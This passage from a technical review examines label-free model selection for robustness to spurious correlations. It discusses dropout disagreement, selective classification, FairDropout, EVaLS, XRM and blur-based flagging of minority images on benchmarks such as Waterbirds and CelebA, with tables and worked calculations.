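The model that gets every minority image wrong has the lowest overall disagreement rate. It relies on the background so strongly that switching off half the units rarely changes its answer. The first model gets every image right, but its rate is about 16 times as high because its minority scores are close to zero.

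If one counts every combination of units exactly, instead of using the normal approximation, the order of the last two models depends on how one treats scores of exactly zero. The first model has by far the highest rate however one counts. An evenly split validation set, like the one in Waterbirds, would separate the last two more clearly, with rates of 0.54% for the model that relies on the background and 0.08% for the one that ignores it. But the first model's rate would then be 9.5%, so the rule would still select a model that is wrong on the whole minority over one that is right on all of it.

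The formulas are symmetric in *C* and *S*, so a model with *C* = 4 and *S* = 1 has exactly the same disagreement as the one with *C* = 1 and *S* = 4, on both majority and minority images, even though one classifies every minority image correctly and the other gets them all wrong. Without class labels, an engineer could not use this rate to tell the two models apart, however much data was available.

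Choosing the model with the most disagreement instead wouldn't help. As a network comes to rely less on the background and more on the bird, its minority score rises from negative to positive. Disagreement on the minority starts low, peaks at 50% when the bird and the background cancel, and then falls again. The same rate can therefore come from a network that still relies mostly on the background or from one that now relies mostly on the bird.

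The rate also depends on how many units carry each feature. If each feature in the first model were spread over 40 units instead of 10, its predictions without dropout would be identical, but dropout would change only 4% of the minority predictions instead of 19%. Candidates with different widths, weight penalties or learning rates may spread the same evidence over different numbers of units, so differences between their rates would partly reflect this spread. Unlike this example, real networks have scores that vary between images and units that respond to both features. That could make the rule work better on some sets of candidates, but the example gives no reason to expect it to.

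### Dropout confidence on minority groups

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested the rule's assumption that predictions stable under dropout tend to be correct. They studied selective classifiers, which abstain when their confidence is below a threshold. If confidence is informative, raising the threshold should make the remaining answers more accurate.

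They trained standard models on five datasets and measured confidence in two ways. The first was the softmax probability of the predicted class. For the second, they ran each example through the network 10 times with a dropout rate of 0.1 and took the inverse of the standard deviation of that probability, so steadier predictions counted as more confident. Average accuracy rose on every dataset as the classifier abstained more. The table shows the worst group's results with dropout confidence.

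| Dataset | Spurious feature | Worst-group accuracy as abstentions increase |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Gender | Tends to fall |
| Waterbirds | Background | No consistent rise |
| CheXpert-device (chest X-rays) | Support device, such as a chest tube | No consistent rise |
| CivilComments | Mention of Christianity | No consistent rise |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Dropout confidence did slightly worse than softmax confidence. Worst-group accuracy dropped more noticeably on Waterbirds, and the improvements on CheXpert-device were much smaller. The extra passes through the network therefore gave no benefit over softmax confidence, which the model already produces.

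Even where the worst group benefited, other groups often benefited more. On MultiNLI, abstaining on the half of examples with the lowest softmax confidence raised accuracy from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the second-worst.

The theory in Jones and colleagues' paper explains why a group can get worse. Give each example a margin equal to the model's confidence, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the margins in a group, accuracy at a confidence threshold *τ* is

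$$A(\tau) = \frac{1 - F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

For a broad family of symmetric distributions that includes the normal, they prove that raising the threshold increases accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if accuracy starts below 50%. For example, if margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a majority group with a mean margin of 1 starts at 84% accuracy and reaches 96% at a threshold of 1. A minority group with a mean margin of −0.25 starts at 40% and falls to 32% at the same threshold, because more of its confident predictions are wrong than right.

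Abstaining ranks examples within one model, so these experiments don't directly test whether the disagreement rate can rank models. But they show that stability under dropout is a poor sign of correctness on the groups that matter here. On CelebA, the more stable predictions for the worst group were more often wrong. The model with *C* = 1 and *S* = 4 also gets its low disagreement rate from predictions that are stable but wrong.

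Jones and colleagues found that softmax confidence became much more useful after training with group DRO. The groups then had similar accuracies before any abstention, and abstaining consistently improved accuracy on the worst group. Confidence was therefore most reliable for models that had already been trained with group labels.

### Recent work on uncertainty and shortcuts

Dropout uncertainty was also misleading in a newer audio study. Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SECURE-AI*, ran a small cough-detection network 20 times per recording with dropout on, and measured uncertainty by the entropy of the average prediction. Entropy was lower for wrong predictions (0.451) than for right ones (0.571). Keeping only the half of the recordings with the lowest uncertainty reduced accuracy from 78.2% to 60.4%. Many of the errors were confident false alarms, often caused by speech, on which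 the 20 passes agreed.

The detector's threshold may explain part of this result. The detector reports a cough only when the probability is above 0.7, so a recording with a probability of 0.6 counts as "not a cough" even though its entropy is close to the maximum. If that answer is correct, it raises the measured uncertainty of the correct predictions. The dataset also isn't a spurious-correlation benchmark and has no group accuracies, so the result is a reason for caution about dropout uncertainty in general, but weaker evidence about minority groups than the earlier experiments on CelebA.

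Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, found a case where a spurious feature increased disagreement. They trained ensembles of three networks to sort the digits 1 to 9 into three classes, with a colour for each class as the spurious feature, and tested them on zeros, which the networks had never seen. When the colour was a strong enough cue in training, the three networks gave different answers to most of the test images, each with nearly full confidence. Without the colour cue, the networks disagreed this completely on only a few images.

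Choosing the ensemble with the least disagreement would have worked there. But a zero belongs to none of the three classes, while the background of a waterbird on land clearly points to the wrong class. Wimmer and colleagues note that networks can all learn the same shortcut and agree. In one of their experiments, where a single coloured pixel identified the class in every training image, the networks began to agree again later in training. Their experiments also used separately trained networks, not dropout.

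Dropout disagreement still seems untested as a way to choose among large language models with spurious correlations. *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2025) creates 30 dropout variants of each model for every question, but compares their uncertainty with that of people, not with accuracy on minority groups. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) addresses a related problem, how spurious correlations undermine hallucination detection.

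### FairDropout

Dropout can also change what a network learns. *FairDropout* (Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2025) uses it to confine memorisation to units that can later be removed.

They began by looking for memorisation in a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA. For 100 training images from the minority group and 100 from the other groups, they removed the units most important to each prediction one at a time until the prediction changed. Predictions for the minority images changed after far fewer removals, which suggests that the network had memorised these images with a few dedicated units. Removing the units found for a minority image improved worst-group accuracy on the test set in about 75% of cases.

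This experiment is weak support for using dropout disagreement to find minority images. It removed carefully chosen units, while ordinary dropout removes random ones and will usually miss a small set. It also used training images. A network can't have memorised the validation images, so its predictions on them may not be fragile in the same way.

FairDropout divides the units of a layer into two sets before training. A share *p*<sub>gen</sub> of the units is active for every image. Each training image also gets its own fixed random selection of the remaining units, each chosen with probability *p*<sub>mem</sub>. These remaining units can store details of individual images, and FairDropout switches them all off at test time. On CelebA, worst-group test accuracy was about 45% with these units on and about 80% with them off.

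Nanfack and Belilovsky compared the method with results from Yang, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark obtained without group labels for training or validation. They appear to have swapped two of the standard-training results in their table, which lists 57.6% under Waterbirds, while the benchmark gives that figure for CelebA. The next table corrects this.

| Dataset | Standard training | FairDropout |
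|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 57.6% | 75.6% |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 77.8% |
| MetaShift | 82.1% | 85.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 70.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.6% | 70.6% |

The improvement is largest on CelebA, but sampling the classes equally reaches 74.1%, within the noise of FairDropout's result. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer on class-balanced validation data does better, at 89.0%. Combining that with FairDropout gives 89.9%.

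FairDropout still requires model selection. With *p*<sub>mem</sub> fixed at 0.1, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 56.1% when half of the units were active for every image and 71.7% when a fifth were. The best layer to apply it to also depends on the dataset. Nanfack and Belilovsky chose all these settings by worst-class accuracy, which requires class labels but no measure of disagreement.

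## Signals from the fully trained model: inferred environments and blurred images

Someone who downloads a trained network usually gets only the final weights. Repeating the training run to save an early checkpoint may cost too much or require data that the network's makers haven't released. Some methods therefore infer groups from the finished network, which also avoids deciding when to stop training a reference model. EVaLS is one such method. Its developers ranked candidates both by inferred groups and by true group labels, so the results show fairly directly what the labels add.

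### How EVaLS retrains and selects

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduces EVaLS, short for environment-based validation and loss-based sampling. EVaLS starts from a network that has finished standard training and keeps its features fixed. It then splits the validation set at random into two parts, one for retraining the last layer and one for comparing the retrained models.

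To choose data for retraining, EVaLS sorts each class's examples by the trained network's loss and takes the *k* with the highest loss and the *k* with the lowest. Many of the high-loss examples come from the minority group, while hardly any of the low-loss ones do, so the combined set should be better balanced than the whole class.

Ghaznavi and colleagues prove that exact balance is possible if the network's scores are normally distributed within each group and vary more in the minority than in the majority. Scores did vary more in the minority in the Waterbirds and CelebA classes they measured. But exact balance may require different numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples, and EVaLS takes the same number of each. On CelebA, scores for "blond" averaged 6.4 for blond women and −1.0 for blond men, with standard deviations of 6.5 and 7.6. If the scores are normal and men are 6% of the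 blond class, the 3% of blond images with the highest loss would be about 42% men and the 3% with the lowest loss about 1% men. The combined set would be about 22% men, much more than the original 6% but well short of half.

To compare candidates, EVaLS divides the other part of the validation set into two environments, a term for subsets with different distributions. It uses an existing procedure called EIIL, which gives each example *i* a probability *q<sub>i</sub>* of belonging to an environment and looks for the probabilities that maximise

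$$\left|\,\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,\ell\big(w f(x_i),\, y_i\big)\right| \quad \text{at } w = 1$$

Here *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the trained network's output before the softmax, *ℓ* is the loss, and *w* is a number that multiplies the output. The derivative measures how much the loss in the environment would change if the network became slightly more confident in all its predictions. More confidence lowers the loss on images whose background points to the right class and raises it on images whose background points to the wrong one, so a split with a large derivative should separate the two kinds of image.

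EVaLS then divides both environments by class and scores each candidate by its worst-environment accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the resulting parts. The candidates differ in *k* and in the strength of a penalty on the last layer's weights, with 135 combinations on Waterbirds and 126 on CelebA.

### Selection with and without group labels

Ghaznavi and colleagues also ran an otherwise identical version that selects by worst-group accuracy with true labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracies with standard deviations over three runs.

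| Dataset | Standard training | EVaLS, inferred environments | EVaLS, group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 88.4 ± 3.1 | 89.4 ± 0.3 |
| CelebA | 47.4 ± 2.3 | 85.3 ± 0.4 | 84.6 ± 1.6 |
| UrbanCars | 18.7 ± 2.0 | 82.1 ± 0.9 | 83.5 ± 1.7 |

None of the three differences is clearly larger than the noise. On Waterbirds, though, selecting without labels gave a standard deviation ten times as large.

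The CelebA row is the most informative. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced, which makes selection easier. On UrbanCars, the validation labels cover only one of the two spurious features. They therefore distinguish only four of the eight test groups, so the right-hand column doesn't represent full group labels.

Worst-group accuracy on the validation data differed between the best and worst settings by about 10 points on Waterbirds, 16 on CelebA and 25 on UrbanCars. But many settings were close to the best, so a random choice might have done reasonably well too. Ghaznavi and colleagues don't report results for choosing settings at random, by average accuracy or by worst-class accuracy. Their experiment therefore shows that inferred environments can match group labels here, but not that they beat simpler rules.

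The same environments worked less well for other methods. The next table compares their results with published results for selection with group labels. DFR still uses group labels to retrain its last layer, so only its model selection is done without them.

| Method | Waterbirds, inferred | Waterbirds, labels | CelebA, inferred | CelebA, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 92.2% | 92.9% | 85.6% | 88.3% |
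| AFR | 82.6% | 90.4% | 72.5% | 82.0% |

AFR lost eight to ten points. The columns come from different papers, so differences in the searches may account for part of this. The drop may also occur because a low value of AFR's setting *γ* leaves the data almost as imbalanced as before. Every EVaLS candidate has already trained on a better-balanced set, so EVaLS's selection rule has fewer weak interventions to avoid.

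### What the inferred environments contain

A calculation for two classes shows what EIIL's objective rewards. Let *m* be the amount by which the network's output for the right class exceeds its output for the other. An example then contributes

$$-\frac{m}{1+e^{m}}$$

to the derivative. This is −0.03 for a confidently correct example with *m* = 5 and +4.97 for a confidently wrong one with *m* = −5. Since every correct example contributes a negative number and every error a positive one, the exact maximum would put all the errors in one environment and all the correct examples in the other.

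Ghaznavi and colleagues tested that division directly. They also tried one that takes less compute, in which they put a random linear layer on top of the trained features and divided the images by whether this layer classified them correctly.

| Validation set divided by | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 88.4 ± 3.1 | 85.3 ± 0.4 | 82.1 ± 0.9 |
| Errors of the trained model | 82.1 ± 1.2 | 48.4 ± 11.6 | 79.2 ± 2.9 |
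| Errors of a random last layer | 88.7 ± 1.0 | 78.1 ± 5.1 | 82.4 ± 3.2 |

Dividing the images by the trained model's errors failed on CelebA, where the selected models did no better on the worst group than standard training. Ghaznavi and colleagues attribute this to mislabelled and corrupted images, which the trained model gets wrong regardless of group. The non-blond class has no minority group, so the part containing its errors is probably mostly such images, yet a minimum over all four parts counts that part as much as any other. The selected models' average accuracy was only 69.5%, which suggests they did better on the difficult images by misclassifying many ordinary ones. The drop of 37 points is larger than the 16-point range reported for CelebA, so the two experiments may not have covered the same settings.

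If EIIL's exact solution is the division that failed, EIIL must succeed by stopping at a different one. Ghaznavi and colleagues ran the search for 20,000 steps with a small learning rate. Confidently correct examples barely affect the objective, so they may stay close to their starting assignments and end up in both environments, where they dilute the difficult images. The number of search steps would then matter much as the stopping time of an early reference model does. Ghaznavi and colleagues used the same number on every dataset, so it didn't need separate tuning on these three.

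The random layer works surprisingly well, which suggests that the trained features separate the groups so clearly that even an arbitrary line through them often divides the data usefully. But the result depends on which random layer is drawn, and on CelebA the standard deviation was five points.

### CivilComments and MultiNLI

Ghaznavi and colleagues measure how well a division works by its group shift, the difference in the minority's share between a class's two environments. On Waterbirds, the group shift was 17 points for landbirds and 51 for waterbirds. For blond people in CelebA, it was 14 points, so men must make up at least 14% of one environment. That minimum is just above the one in nine (11%) needed to choose model B over model A in the first section's example, and far below the five in nine (56%) needed to choose B over C.

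On CivilComments, the shift was 0.8 points for the class with the minority group. On MultiNLI, it was 1.1 and 1.9 points for two of the three classes. When the environments are this similar, worst-environment accuracy is close to worst-class accuracy, so the inferred environments add almost nothing. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore exclude both datasets from the label-free version. With group labels for selection, the method reached 68.0% on CivilComments and 75.1% on MultiNLI, compared with 61.2% and 64.8% for standard training, so the loss-based sampling still helped.

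They argue that the shifts are small because the attributes in these datasets don't predict the class and so leave little trace in the network's output. This is plausible for CivilComments, where mentioning an identity is only weakly related to toxicity, but less convincing for MultiNLI, where most pairs with a negation word are contradictions.

The exclusion creates a practical problem because measuring group shift requires group labels. Without them, an engineer can't check whether a new dataset is more like CelebA or CivilComments.

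### A second shortcut without labels

Group labels can also be incomplete, since people can label only the spurious features they know about. To test this, Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset of 40,000 images with two spurious features. The network has to classify the top half of each image as a vehicle or an animal. The bottom half shows a digit or a piece of clothing, coloured red or green. The type of object in the bottom half matches the class 75% of the time, and its colour matches 85%, 90% or 95% of the time. The group labels cover only the object type, but the test accuracy is for the worst of all eight groups.

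| Method | Colour matches 85% | Colour matches 90% | Colour matches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 68.3 ± 1.5 | 50.6 ± 1.0 | 36.8 ± 2.0 |
| DFR | 70.7 ± 0.5 | 60.2 ± 1.2 | 42.7 ± 2.7 |
| EVaLS, selected with labels | 70.1 ± 2.9 | 63.6 ± 1.3 | 48.5 ± 0.8 |
| EVaLS, inferred environments | 73.0 ± 4.8 | 67.1 ± 4.2 | 51.2 ± 1.4 |

Selecting by inferred environments did about three points better than selecting by the incomplete labels at every level, but only the difference at 95% is clearly larger than the noise. The labels contain no information about colour, so a model that relies heavily on colour can still score well on the labelled groups. The inferred environments come from the network's own outputs, which reflect both features.

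At 95%, though, even the best method gets barely half of the worst group right, and its average accuracy is 77.5%, compared with 95.4% for standard training. DFR did far better when it had labels for both features. Inferred environments are therefore useful when nobody has noticed a shortcut, but on this dataset they worked much less well than labelling the shortcut.

### XRM

Cross-risk minimisation (XRM), proposed by Pezeshki and colleagues, avoids early stopping in another way. It trains two networks on separate random halves of the training set. Neither network can memorise the images in the other's half, so its mistakes on them remain informative however long training lasts.

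An ordinary network would still classify many minority images correctly, so XRM pushes both networks towards the spurious feature. Whenever a network misclassifies an image from the other half, XRM may replace the image's label with the wrong prediction. With *C* classes and a predicted probability *p* for the wrong class, it does so with probability

$$\Big(p - \frac{1}{C}\Big)\,\frac{C}{C-1}$$

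With two classes, a wrong prediction at 90% confidence changes the label 80% of the time, and one at 50% never does. If the first network mistakes a gull in a forest for a landbird, the second network is likely to train on that gull with the label "landbird", and so relies more on the forest. At the end, XRM assigns an image to the minority if either network disagrees with the image's original label. It does the same for the validation set, so both training and model selection have two pseudo-groups per class.

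XRM has two selection steps. For the pair of networks, Pezeshki and colleagues tried ten hyperparameter settings and kept the one with the most changed labels, ignoring any that misclassified a whole class. For the final model, they tried ten settings and chose the setting and stopping point with the highest accuracy on the worst inferred group.

With these groups, group DRO reached 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, compared with 86.5% and 88.3% with human labels. But this comparison changes the groups used for both training and selection. Standard training doesn't use groups to fit the model, so it isolates their effect on selection. The next table gives its worst-group accuracies, averaged over ten runs. When selecting without groups, Pezeshki and colleagues used worst-class accuracy.

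| Dataset | Worst class | Worst group, human labels | Worst group, XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4 ± 0.9 | 66.4 ± 0.9 | 66.4 ± 0.9 |
| CelebA | 54.3 ± 2.7 | 55.1 ± 1.8 | 58.6 ± 3.8 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 ± 2.0 | 72.0 ± 1.2 | 69.1 ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | 67.2 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 0.5 | 64.7 ± 9.8 |
| MetaShift | 64.2 ± 1.0 | 69.8 ± 3.3 | 71.7 ± 2.1 |
| Mean of all 7 datasets | 58.3 | 60.8 | 60.1 |

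On average, selecting models with human group labels gained 2.5 points over selecting by worst-class accuracy, and XRM's inferred groups recovered 1.8 of those points. Most of the 1.8-point gain came from MetaShift. On CivilComments, selecting with XRM's groups did worse than selecting by worst-class accuracy, and the results varied widely between runs. This is a second sign that groups inferred from a trained model are unreliable for selection on that dataset.

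These comparisons are limited in two ways. The candidates from standard training mostly share the same weakness, so choosing among them can't change much. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose the hyperparameters from a single seed and repeated only the chosen setting, so the ten runs don't show how often selection with XRM's groups would find a good setting.

### Pseudo-group selection in two other methods

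Two other methods choose models using groups they infer themselves, though both get these groups from briefly trained networks. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (Roburin, Corbière and colleagues, 2022) trains a network for a few iterations, clusters the images by statistics that capture texture and colour, and applies group DRO to the clusters. The method reached 85.3% on Waterbirds and 80.3% on CelebA with hyperparameters chosen by pseudo-group accuracy, compared with 85.3% and 77.9% with the hyperparameters that Sagawa and colleagues had found using true group labels. This comparison is less strict than the one for EVaLS because the label-based hyperparameters were tuned for the true groups instead of these clusters.

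Garg and colleagues also used their checkpoint-ranking score, described earlier, to tune learning rates, penalties and sampling over 50 to 100 trials per dataset, and to decide whether to split the groups again. On CelebA, a second split lowered the score from 70.2% to 65.7% and true worst-group accuracy from 86.1% to 82.0%, so rejecting the split was the right choice on average. No version was tuned with true group labels, so these results don't show how much accuracy is lost by tuning without them.

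### When the simple feature is the right one

All these methods assume that the feature a network learns most easily is the spurious one. Pezeshki and colleagues show what happens when it isn't, using coloured digits in which both shape and colour predict the label. In some versions, shape still predicts the label at test time and colour becomes misleading, while in others it is the other way round. The table gives average test accuracies, and the percentages in the first column show how often each feature matches the label in training.

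| Training data | Feature that still works at test time | Standard training | XRM with group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Shape | 37% | 71% |
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Colour | 85% | 57% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Shape | 67% | 82% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Colour | 75% | 40% |

The first two rows have indistinguishable training data, as do the last two. No score computed from such data can show whether to use XRM or standard training, however well the score identifies groups. An engineer has to know something about the task, for example that a bird's species doesn't depend on the background. This knowledge takes much less work to get than labels for every image, but it is still information about the spurious feature.

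### Flagging training images by blurring them

Kumar looks for minority examples among the training images after the network has fitted them. The test runs each image through the converged network twice, once as it is and once blurred, and flags it if the predicted class changes. Blurring perturbs the input, unlike dropout, which perturbs the network's units. The blur spans about a tenth of the image's width, enough to remove fine detail while leaving colours and large shapes.

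The flags divide each class into two pseudo-groups. Kumar then trains a new network on samples drawn equally from all four groups. The next table gives the results on Waterbirds, and its last three columns show test accuracies.

| Group | Training images flagged | Standard training | Balanced by blur | Balanced by true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
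| Landbirds on water | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with true labels. The test flagged 462 images, of which 169 (36.6%, its precision) belonged to a minority group. It found 70.4% of all minority images (its recall). Just Train Twice's error set on Waterbirds had a recall of about 49% and a precision of about 46%, with a stopping epoch chosen using group labels.

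Low precision seems to have limited the gains for landbirds, although Kumar argues that it does little harm because giving extra weight to a majority image does little damage. Only 34% of the flagged landbirds stood on water, while 51% of the flagged waterbirds stood on land. After balancing, about 18% of the landbirds in training would be on water and about 26% of the waterbirds on land, compared with half for both under true labels. Accuracy on landbirds on water rose by only 3 points, compared with 12 when true labels were used.

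The experiment covers one dataset and one random seed, and Kumar did not test other amounts of blur. Kumar also used the test to pick examples for retraining, not to compare models. An engineer could use the same test to divide a validation set, but model selection needs higher precision. Even the 51% precision for waterbirds is slightly below the five in nine (about 56%) required to separate models B and C.

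### Memorisation and the early training period

The case for early checkpoints is that minority and majority examples look different only until the network fits both. Kumar argues that they still differ after convergence, but that it takes a different measurement to show it. The network classifies majority images by a shared rule but memorises minority images individually, and a memorised answer should be easier to disturb.

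These claims are compatible. A converged network's predictions on its own training images contain little information about groups, but methods can get that information by perturbing the images, as Kumar does, or by using images the network hasn't trained on, as EVaLS and XRM do. Early training is therefore the informative period mainly for methods that use predictions on unperturbed training images.

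The blur results may have a cause other than memorisation. Blurring removes much of the bird's detail but leaves a recognisable lake or forest. Even a network that had properly learned to recognise a gull in a forest might switch to "landbird" once the gull is blurred, because only the forest is still clear. If so, the test suits Waterbirds particularly well. It might flag quite different images on CelebA, where hair colour would survive the blur.

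Kumar reports preliminary evidence that the signal is weaker at earlier checkpoints. Both explanations predict this, since an early network that relies on the background would give the same answer with or without the blur. Validation images would better distinguish the two explanations, because the network can't have memorised them. If memorisation is the cause, predictions for minority images should flip only slightly more often than those for majority images. If the blur works by hiding the bird, minority images should still flip more often, but only when the network classified them correctly without the blur.
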